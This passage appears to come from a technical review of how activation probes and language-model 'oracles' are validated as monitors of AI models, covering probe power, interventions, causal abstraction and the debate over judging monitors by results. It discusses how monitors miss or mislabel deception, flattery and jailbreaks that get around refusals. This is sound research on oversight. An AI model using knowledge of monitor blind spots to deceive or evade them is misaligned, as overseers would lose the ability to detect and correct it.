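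Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how much D(q) matters in practice. They compared BERT, a language model whose activations depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed embedding. A word's BERT activation identifies the word, so in theory it must contain at least as much information about the part of speech as the fastText embedding does. For each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the best. The estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages. In English it was higher by 0.16 bits out of 3.61, but in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, which would be impossible with perfect probes. On a harder task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, the estimate for BERT was higher in every language, but by 12 per cent at most. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on defining how easily a property can be extracted. Description length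 and usable information are two attempts to do that.

Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing control tasks with control functions, which leave the labels unchanged and remove information from the activations. In the comparison with fastText, the control function replaces each activation with a fixed embedding of the word. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two kinds of control are nearly equivalent and that their experiments show strong agreement. The theoretical argument is sound if the randomisation is perfect, but the measured rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz point out that correlations are just as low when a single criterion is measured by accuracy and by loss, but this is better evidence of noisy measurements than of agreement.

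The most powerful probe is the right choice for some purposes. An operator monitoring a model wants the lowest error rates on new traffic and can use whatever architecture achieves them. A researcher who claims that activations do not contain a property also needs a powerful probe, since a weak one may miss a property that is there. But success with a powerful probe is weak evidence that the model represents a property, because much of the computation may have happened in the probe.

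### Othello-GPT

In research on Othello-GPT, the choice of probe changed what researchers believed about the model. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learnt to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board. But the moves determine the state of the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct it by replaying the game itself.

The first researchers to probe the model tried to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, but probes with a hidden layer succeeded, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Changing the representation that the nonlinear probes had found changed the model's moves, so those probes had located something the model used.

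The relabelling that Lee and colleagues describe, from colours to "mine" and "yours", revised this conclusion. If the model keeps track of which pieces belong to the player about to move, the colour of a piece depends on two facts:

| Player to move | Owner of the piece | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

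This case has the same structure as the example with two entries. If the activations encode the turn and the owner along separate directions, no linear probe can combine them into a colour, but a probe with one hidden layer can. The nonlinear probes were therefore computing "black" from the turn and the owner, which the model did represent.

Each of the earlier results would have been misleading on its own. The linear probes' failure showed that the model lacked a linear representation of black and white, not that it lacked one of the board. The nonlinear probes' success showed that the information was there, but not how the model organised it. So when only a nonlinear probe works, it is worth looking for simpler properties that the probe could be combining to produce its answer.

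Like any revised theory, a relabelling found in this way needs new data to confirm it. In the Othello case, the risk of a lucky fit was small because the new labels followed from the rules of the game and accuracy rose so much.

### Linear readouts from random features

The Othello result might suggest that a successful linear probe settles the matter. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that it does not. They start from a known result about random features. Each unit in a wide network with random weights computes some arbitrary curved function of the input. With enough such functions, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth target, much as a sum of many waves can approximate a curve. If f(x) contains enough random features, then for any tolerance ε there are weights W for which

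average of ‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε

where z(x) is the property to decode. The network has learnt nothing about z, and a linear probe reads it anyway. The small untrained network that Alain and Bengio probed was an early practical example.

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with what they call a linear world model, in which the properties account for most of the variation in the activations and do so linearly. They propose three diagnostics to distinguish the two:

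- **Reverse predictivity.** An ordinary probe predicts the properties from the activations. This test fits a linear map in the other direction and measures what share of the variance of the activations it explains, the reverse R². If an activation has ten independent entries of equal variance and one of them is the property, a probe reads the property perfectly but the reverse R² is only 0.1.
- **Spectral concentration.** This measures how far the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the properties.
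- **Generalisation to new conditions.** A probe trained on one kind of input should work on another kind that has the same underlying properties, such as the same scene in a different drawing style.

The diagnostics were tested in a simulation with two properties, the coordinates of a point in a square. The simulation passed the coordinates through 256 random waves and then through a network with one hidden layer. The network either kept its random weights or was trained to output the coordinates. One trained version also had a penalty on large weights, which discourages storing the coordinates along directions with little variance. The results are for a hidden layer of 1,024 units.

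| | Random weights | Trained, no penalty | Trained, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates from activations (forward R²) | about 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activations from coordinates (reverse R²) | about 0.2 | 0.784 | 0.994 |
| Variance along the two leading directions | 25% | – | 99.6% |

The forward R², which a linear probe reports, did not distinguish the three networks. In the random network it was already nearly 1 at a width of about 100. The reverse R² differed across all three. In the trained network with the penalty, the two leading directions were the two coordinates. In the random network, the coordinates explained about 70 per cent of the variance along the leading direction, and this share fell towards 20 per cent as more directions were included. Generalisation distinguished the networks less clearly, because very wide random networks did almost as well as trained ones outside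 the training range.

Real networks fell in between. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with known positions of people and animals and gave them to DINOv3, a widely used image model. A linear probe recovered the positions with an R² of 0.88. On the same architecture with random weights, the R² was 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe. The reverse R², for predicting the representation from the positions, was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. When a probe trained on one drawing style was tested on another, its average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. Training had added something random features lacked, but the positions still made up a minor part of what the model represented.

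A low reverse R² does not count against most claims that a language model represents a property. If a model encodes a thousand independent properties with equal variance, each accounts for a thousandth of the total, so a perfect linear encoding of one of them, such as stakes, would score 0.001. Kutluozen and colleagues partly allow for this by dividing the reverse R² by the highest value that any set of the same number of properties could reach. They also warn that their first two diagnostics undervalue properties stored along directions with little variance, and that the diagnostics rule out only a linear world model of the chosen properties. For a single concept, it is more useful to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and to check whether the trained model's advantage holds on a new kind of text.

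### Decoders that answer in sentences

The most expressive probes in use are language models themselves. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. The oracle receives them as follows:

1. The researchers run the original model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer.
2. They write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and put one placeholder token in front of it for each recorded activation.
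3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder. They rescale v so that both have the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
4. The oracle writes its answer.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's system prompt, yes/no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the recorded activations. Earlier decoders answered narrower questions. For example, Choi and colleagues (2025), whom Karvonen and colleagues cite, trained one to describe a model's beliefs about its user.

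Later decoders need fewer labelled answers or describe activations more freely. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and a second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original activation closely. Oracle Lens, by Gurnee and colleagues, also writes short descriptions that researchers can convert back into directions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests it on sentences whose completion requires an intermediate concept, so each description has a known target.

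A description that allows accurate reconstruction of an activation can still be false. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that autoencoder descriptions contain false claims about the model's input, and that these do not become rarer with training. A description only has to help the second model rebuild the activation, and a false detail may help as much as a true one. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in such decoders, losing details specific to the source and adding plausible details that the activation does not support. It lists the language patterns the decoder has learned among the possible causes.

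### Whether an answer comes from the activations

A decoder can give a correct answer in at least two ways that don't depend on the processing of the model under study. It may recover the original text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Or it may recover only a name and supply the rest from its own training. If the activations encode "Japan" and the question is about currency, a decoder that has learned what Japan's currency is will answer "yen" even if the model under study never learned it.

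Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They used six sets of factual questions from earlier studies, on topics such as currencies and athletes' sports. They compared two decoders with an ordinary copy of the same model that received only the text. One decoder was trained for the task, while the other, Patchscopes, inserts activations into a copy that had no such training. The figures are average accuracies.

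| Model | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither decoder beat the model that read the text. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, and had ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. Llama's average accuracy over the six sets was also 0.64. The activations evidently contain enough of the text that the trained decoder could have achieved its results by reconstructing the input, though this does not prove that it did. In a further test, the decoder answered from its own knowledge, which the model under study lacked.

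Neither explanation applies to questions whose answers exist only in the weights, and Karvonen and colleagues used several. In one test, 20 fine-tuned models each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle had been trained only on the original model's activations, so neither its own knowledge nor the prompt contained the word. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. In another test, the researchers taught models the tastes and origins of 100 fictional people and gave the oracle the activations for a prompt that contained only a name. It answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained decoder answered about 5 per cent correctly for the open models.

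These results are good evidence that oracles can read something beyond the input, but much weaker evidence that any single answer is correct, since most of the answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express doubt.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these faults. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer from the first part's activations. This discourages text inversion, but a capable language model can often guess how an argument will continue, so a comparison with a text-only model is still needed. The new questions made the oracle's answers more specific, but it still often invented details.

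Bauer and colleagues also tested a filter that asked the oracle for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Without the filter, the oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time in their version of the test. With it, 94.3 per cent of accepted answers were right, but the filter accepted an answer in only 19.4 per cent of cases, so the oracle gave the correct word in about 18 per cent of all cases. Agreement between ten answers from one oracle is closer to reliability than to validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense. The filter worked here, but ten answers could also agree because the oracle is itself strongly biased towards one word.

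Oracles used as alarms need the same calibration as other probes. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle output "no" so often that its accuracy was 50 per cent, although the difference between the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.83. Even after further training on particular tasks, it did not beat simple linear probes on those tasks, so Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles mainly for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. An investigator can treat the answer as a hypothesis and test it by other means.

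An oracle's failure to mention a concept is poor evidence that the activations lack it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and discusses fine-tuned oracles' blind spots for particular concepts. A linear probe for the same concept is a useful check.

### Evidence by purpose and type of probe

The more a probe can compute, or the more information it already has, the more comparisons a researcher needs before attributing its success to the model. An operator's requirements change much less with the type of probe. Each row of the table adds requirements for a representation claim to those in the rows above it. A use claim needs an intervention whichever type of probe found the information.

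| Type of probe | For an alarm | For a representation claim | If the probe fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Error rates at the chosen threshold, on traffic like the operator's | Edits of rival attributes, the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, and a test on a new kind of text | The model may encode the property nonlinearly, or encode a related one |
| Multilayer | The same, with enough independent cases to reveal overfitting | Control labels or description length, and a search for simpler properties that a linear probe can read | Better evidence that the information is absent, if there was enough training data |
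| Attention or multi-layer transformer | The same, plus a comparison with a text classifier trained on the same cases | The same probe on word embeddings alone, and cases in which the text does not determine the label | Better evidence still, but only for the tokens and layers it reads |
| Natural-language decoder | A fixed question and a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then error rates as for any other alarm | The same question with the text only and with activations from an unrelated input, facts that exist only in the model's weights, and a separate check of each statement | Very little, since the decoder may be unable to express what the activations contain |

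## Whether the model uses what the probe reads, and whether a monitor needs to know

Even a perfect probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

People disagree about whether a monitor's operator needs to test that the model uses what the probe reads. Some judge a monitor only by its measured performance. Others reply that performance on current traffic is a poor guide to performance on future traffic unless someone knows why the monitor works.

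### Properties that a task does not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks encode properties that do not help with their task. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks were trained only on pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task because it never varied. Others were trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

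The team did the same with the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the sentence's subject, then of its object. They trained probes to read each property. The table gives the probes' accuracy on one type of network. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property never varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
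| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. Accuracy for tense was 82.5 per cent with these embeddings, but 61.4 per cent in networks that learnt their embeddings from scratch. Probes on current language models face the same complication on a larger scale, because these models learn from text on almost every subject before developers train them for a particular purpose.

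Ravichander and colleagues changed the training data, not the activations. Their results show that a probe can detect a property whether or not the task requires it, but they don't show that the networks trained on mixed tenses ignored tense.

### Removing, adding and swapping information

Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly in 2021 with a method they called amnesic probing, which makes a model forget a property. To remove a linear probe's direction w from an activation h, researchers compute

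h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For the activation h = (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) used earlier to explain linear probes, w · h is 1.1 and ‖w‖² is 0.89, so h′ is about (1.01, −1.37, 0.99). The dot product of h′ and w is 0. After this edit the probe gives every input the same score.

After researchers remove a probe's direction from a model's activations, a new probe may still find the property along another direction. They therefore train another probe on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear probes do no better than chance. Then they run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure how much worse it predicts words. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property hurt the model's predictions.

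Researchers can also add information by steering the model, which replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. To swap information between inputs, they use activation patching, recording activations from one input and inserting them while the model processes another. The table shows what each test could reveal about the high-stakes probe.

| Intervention | Example | If the answer becomes more or less cautious | If nothing changes |
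|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Take the "stakes" direction out of the insulin question | The answer depended on something in what the researcher removed | The model may not use the information, or may have another copy |
| Add | Add the direction to a request for a birthday invitation | The direction can influence the answer | The push may have been too weak, or the direction wrong |
| Swap | Insert activations from the insulin question into the birthday request | Some difference between the two inputs affects the answer | The model may rely on other tokens or layers |

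Each test needs a control, because a striking change can come from how researchers summarise their data. *Language Models as Models of Language*, discussed below, reviews successful cases. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered a model along a direction that separated cases where it carried an error forward through its chain of thought from cases where it did not. Within each of three types of example, the error rate stayed flat, as it did for a random direction. An early summary seemed to show the rate rising from 5.3 to 30.3 per cent because it pooled the three types, whose error rates of about 0, 0 and 94 per cent average 31 per cent whatever direction is added.

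A failed intervention needs a different control, an intervention that should work. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, also steered along the direction in which the model's own answers vary. If that had no effect, the problem would probably be the steering itself.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two experiments that support the claim that BERT uses the grammatical information it encodes. In one, researchers altered BERT's encoding of where a relative clause begins and ends. The effect on its choice between singular and plural verbs suggested that BERT uses these boundaries much as English grammar requires. In the other, researchers confirmed that BERT encodes grammatical number, erased this information at different layers and measured the effect on verb agreement. The review treats these experiments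 as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntax, and they are better evidence than probe accuracy alone could be.

### Readable information that does not decide the answer

Several recent studies have found that probes can read information that does not seem to determine what the model does. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-9B answered yes/no questions about short chains of relations, such as "in front of" and "behind". It answered "yes" almost every time, yet the best linear probe could read the correct answer from its activations with an AUROC of 1.00. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, cites a related study, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava's *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (September 2026). That study uses causal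 tests to examine a gap between models' representations of logical validity and their behaviour.

A model that always answers "yes" may still use information about the correct answer, which could raise or lower the probability of "yes" without ever bringing it below that of "no". The activation oracle that almost always answered "no" when asked about flattery is an example, since its probabilities still ranked the cases fairly well. Only an intervention can show whether the information has any influence.

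*Representation Without Control* (2026) tested both linear readout and steering in the open model Gemma. It looked for the realisation effect, a finding that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have locked in. The readout succeeded, but steering did not control the model's answers. The study concludes that claims about mechanisms should require causal control. That is reasonable for claims that a model uses the information, though failed steering along one direction does not show that the information goes unused. The study leaves open whether the result is specific to Gemma, to tasks with numerical answers or to the realisation effect.

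Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. These activations may have carried an intermediate result from which later layers worked out the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the same parts of the image, but swapping those activations no longer affected the answer.

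*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports something similar for function vectors, which are directions that make a language model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. Some of these vectors steered models with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but translating them into the words they make more likely gave incoherent results. A monitor that relies on such translations would miss these vectors, but a trained probe might detect them because it does not need a direction to correspond to any word.

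### What each kind of evidence permits

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these kinds of evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, which a prompt called a jailbreak can get around.

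| Rung | Question | What the evidence permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | A change here affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new jailbreaks |
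| Counterfactual | For a prompt that did jailbreak the model, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this run | Whether the same change would work for other prompts |

Let y be whether the model refuses and h its activations. Association means that p(y | h), the probability of refusal given the observed activations, differs from the overall rate p(y). An intervention concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of refusal after someone sets the activations to h̃. The two conditional probabilities can differ because earlier layers may encode something else, such as alarming words, that affects both h and refusal. In that case, h can predict refusal even if setting h has no effect on refusal.

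Klein's edits to the reviews were also interventions, but they changed the text. They therefore bear on validity in Borsboom's causal sense, not on whether the model uses what the probe reads.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for the simplest claims. With the weights and any random choices fixed, a researcher can run the same jailbreak with and without an edited activation and compare the answers. Doctors can't make this comparison, because they can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. It is much harder to find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change or what else should stay the same.

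The ladder also limits the conclusions we can draw from successful steering. If adding a direction makes a model refuse, Joshi and colleagues call the direction a control handle, but it may still mix several concepts or cause refusal through a mechanism the model does not normally use. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering directions for 950 concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learnt dictionary. The matching feature ranked in the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. This is evidence against the idea that steering directions are the concepts they control, but only if the dictionary contains the right features.

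Joshi and colleagues compared the wording and methods of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers claim too much. About half the claims used words such as "encodes" or "mediates" that could suggest more than the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

### What can go wrong in an intervention

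An experiment that edits activations has its own assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for probing with removal: the property occupies a small part of the activations, the edit removes all of it, and the change in behaviour reflects the property and not something else. None of the ten papers they audited has a section that states such assumptions. They chose the papers themselves, so the audit does not show how common the omission is.

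Edits often damage other functions. In the study of relations such as "in front of", removing four selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) from Qwen3-8B raised the rate at which it gave the same answer to two equivalent versions of a problem from 81 to 93 per cent. Removing random heads had far less effect, so the choice of heads mattered. But accuracy also fell, from 64.5 to 59.0 per cent on the original problems and from 59.5 to 52.0 per cent on the equivalent ones. A model that answered "yes" to everything would be perfectly consistent, so the gain in consistency may have come partly from damage to the model.

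Removing less of the activation would do less damage but might leave some of the property behind. Lin and Liu credit Canby and colleagues (2024) with treating thorough removal and preserving other information as competing aims. Researchers can measure both by training probes on the edited activations for the target property and several unrelated ones.

When a model stores the same information in more than one place, removing one copy can fail to show that the model uses it. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two entries in its activations is above 1, and a harmful request sets both to 2. Setting either one alone to 0 changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither, although it stops refusing when both are 0. For a harmless request with both entries at 0, raising either one above 1 causes a refusal, so a test that adds information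 would suggest that the model uses each entry.

An edit can also produce activations that never occur naturally. In another invented case, the first of two entries is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but no later layer reads it. The second entry triggers a refusal when it reaches 1, but ordinary inputs always leave it at 0. Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between the two entries, v = (1, 1)/√2. The activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) differ along v by (1, 1), so patching from a harmful request into a harmless one gives

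(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

and the model refuses. A probe along v would also separate the two kinds of request perfectly. The probe and the intervention both seem to show that the model uses its record of harm, and both are misleading. Lin and Liu describe work by Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that patching can create illusions of this sort. Comparing edited activations with natural ones can help to reveal the problem, since (0, 1) never occurs on an ordinary input.

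### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

Some properties do not lie along a single direction, so researchers may want to edit activations in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this freedom can make an intervention meaningless. Their subject is causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm:

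1. A researcher proposes an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable.
2. An alignment map, which the researcher usually trains, converts each activation into one part that stands for the variable and another part for everything else.
3. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, moves the variable's part from one to the other, converts the result back into an activation and lets the network continue.
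4. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm would give.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, that each layer can lead to every output, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched in order to the network's layers. They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. If activations identify the input, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm's answer from them and produce an activation that makes the network give the same answer.

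Such maps are also easy to learn in practice. In one experiment, language models completed sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana", and the algorithm's variable was the order of the names. Only the two largest of the four open Pythia models tested learnt the task, yet nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights.

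This is another form of the powerful probe problem, because the map performs computation that the researcher then credits to the network. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, so unlike more complex maps, they distinguished a network that could do the task from one that could not. But researchers cannot safely rely only on linear maps, because models encode some properties nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be.

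They add that their theorem guarantees that a map exists, perhaps as an extreme case of overfitting, but not that it will work on new inputs. The maps in their experiments did work on held-out inputs of the same kind, so an ordinary test set is not enough to protect against a misleading result. A researcher can at least repeat the intervention on an untrained copy of the network and distrust the result if it succeeds there too.

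### The case for judging monitors by results

Because it is hard to establish what a model uses, an operator may prefer to measure only whether the monitor works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, argues for a similar approach to interpretability research in general. It describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards problems that bear directly on safety. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success on them should help with the real goal. For a monitor, such a task might be catching known attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

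Google DeepMind also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and trying more complicated ones only when those fail. Nanda's (2025) talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in its model Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

Sparse autoencoders are a good test of this advice. Researchers hoped they would break activations into features people can understand, such as one for animals or one for violence. A probe that reads these features instead of raw activations might need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up a nuisance variable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this in settings where ordinary probes should struggle: little training data, few positive cases, wrong labels, and test inputs unlike the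 training inputs. Probes using sparse autoencoders sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also detect poor data and misleading correlations about as well as sparse autoencoders could.

Kramár and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and made research on them a lower priority. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reported better results at OpenAI. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o's activations and gave their probes each feature's highest value in the text. With enough training data, these probes outperformed probes on raw activations at detecting harassment, violence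 and false answers to factual questions.

The advantage did not always carry over to new kinds of input. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English text or on conversations and tested them on the rest of the data. In two of four comparisons, probes on dictionary features generalised worse than simple probes that did equally well on familiar inputs. A more reliable method, which also needed fewer labelled examples, was to add a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and probe the model's activations just before it answers. This requires another run of the model, which uses up some of the computation that probes save.

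These results are a good reason to try a simple probe first. They are weaker evidence against the value of understanding, because training a sparse autoencoder doesn't ensure that its features are the ones the model uses. Dictionaries for the same model can also contain different features. Lin and Liu cite a study by Leask and colleagues (2025) in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

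A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the wider strategy, pointing out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a fair argument for funding research with no immediate use, but it is not a reason for an operator to doubt a monitor that works.

### Whether the cost returns at validation

In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Boxo argues that understanding is still necessary, but only later, when the monitor has to be validated. For example, developers may not need to understand the model to train a deception probe, but to validate it they need to know which test cases are really deceptive. This is the criterion problem that Smith and colleagues described.

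Boxo also points out that developers need to know the usual range of scores for harmless models before they can call a score suspiciously high. Models trained in different ways may have different ranges, and their answers may also differ in length, style or language. A threshold based on one harmless model could therefore raise constant false alarms on another. Cooney and colleagues found that a threshold from ordinary conversations was badly placed for their specially trained models, which suggests that such problems are real.

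The argument applies less to alarms for events that people can see in the text. Boxo considers probes for jailbreaks highly reasonable, and accepts that extensive tests of behaviour may be enough to label deception. The work that remains at validation is therefore to get good labels, and intervening on activations is only one way to obtain evidence for them. According to a reply to the post, a probe used only to block the riskiest actions needs neither interpretability nor evaluations of behaviour. That is too permissive, because without some evaluation an operator cannot know whether the blocked actions were risky.

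Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic approach on different grounds. They argue that a probe's success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the probe would succeed there but fail on the real goal. For example, a probe for stakes might detect only urgent words. They say causal analysis identifies the assumption that has to hold, so an operator can check it before deployment and know what kind of failure to expect.

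This is a good argument for stating why a monitor should keep working, but it does not establish that an intervention would show that the monitor will. On Joshi and colleagues' own ladder, an intervention establishes an effect only under the tested conditions, so it does not show that the effect extends to new jailbreaks. They also explain the failures of sparse autoencoders by saying that the training data did not sufficiently determine the right features. That explanation is easy to give after the failures. It would be more persuasive if causal knowledge predicted beforehand which monitors would fail.

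### Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this kind in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks for which researchers had already worked out at least part of the model's mechanism. They fitted their methods on familiar inputs, then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol in a question about prices.

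Their strongest method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model processes a new question in the usual way. It takes the part of the new question's activations that carries a key intermediate result and inserts it into the activations for questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs then match what that intermediate result should produce, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is correct.

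Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence and with linear probes placed either at the last token of the prompt, a common default, or where interventions had located the key variable. The table gives AUROCs for one change to each task. The confidence column shows the best of four versions.

| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Probe at causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
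|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Who received the object? | Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Recall of facts | Question in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | Distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction | Longer input | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |

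Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests. But it needs several extra model runs per input, so the comparison between the two probes, one at the last token and one at the causal location, is more useful to an operator. On familiar factual questions, both probes had an AUROC of 0.895, which gave a developer no reason to prefer either. When the language changed, the last-token probe fell to 0.808, while the probe at the causal location reached 0.910. On the last two tasks, the choice of location made almost no difference.

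In one clear exception, when Huang and colleagues rephrased the sentences about who received an object, the probe at the causal location had an AUROC of 0.665, while a probe on the rest of the activation had 0.749. They also found that some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. So information that strongly affects a model's behaviour may not help a monitor.

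The study tested for correct answers rather than harmful ones, and half of its test cases were errors. It did not report detection at a low false-alarm rate. Its best results came from narrow tasks with a known algorithm, and nobody has a comparably complete account of what leads a large model to deceive someone or assist an attack. The evidence supports using interventions to help choose where a probe should read, but not refusing to deploy an alarm until someone has explained the model.

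Where an operator can collect labelled cases from the new conditions, measuring the alarm's error rates on them takes less work and is more direct than studying mechanisms. Knowing whether the model uses what the probe reads could help more with changes that the operator does not think to test, such as an update with an unexpected side effect. If a model's refusals depend on the record of harm that a probe reads, an update that erases the record should also make the model refuse less often, and the operator may notice this in routine tests of refusal. If the model does not use the record, an update can erase it without any visible change in behaviour. Even when the model does use the record, an update can change both how the model encodes harm and how later layers read it, so that the old probe stops working while refusals stay the same.

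## What acting on a probe score does

A probe's score affects people only when someone acts on it. An operator may block an answer, stop an agent or ask a reviewer to check a conversation, and a developer may delay a model's release or change its training. Consequential validity concerns whether the effects of such actions justify using the score. That depends partly on how often the probe is wrong and how serious its errors are, which varies with the action taken.

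| Use of the score | Who bears a false alarm | Who bears a miss | Evidence of net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
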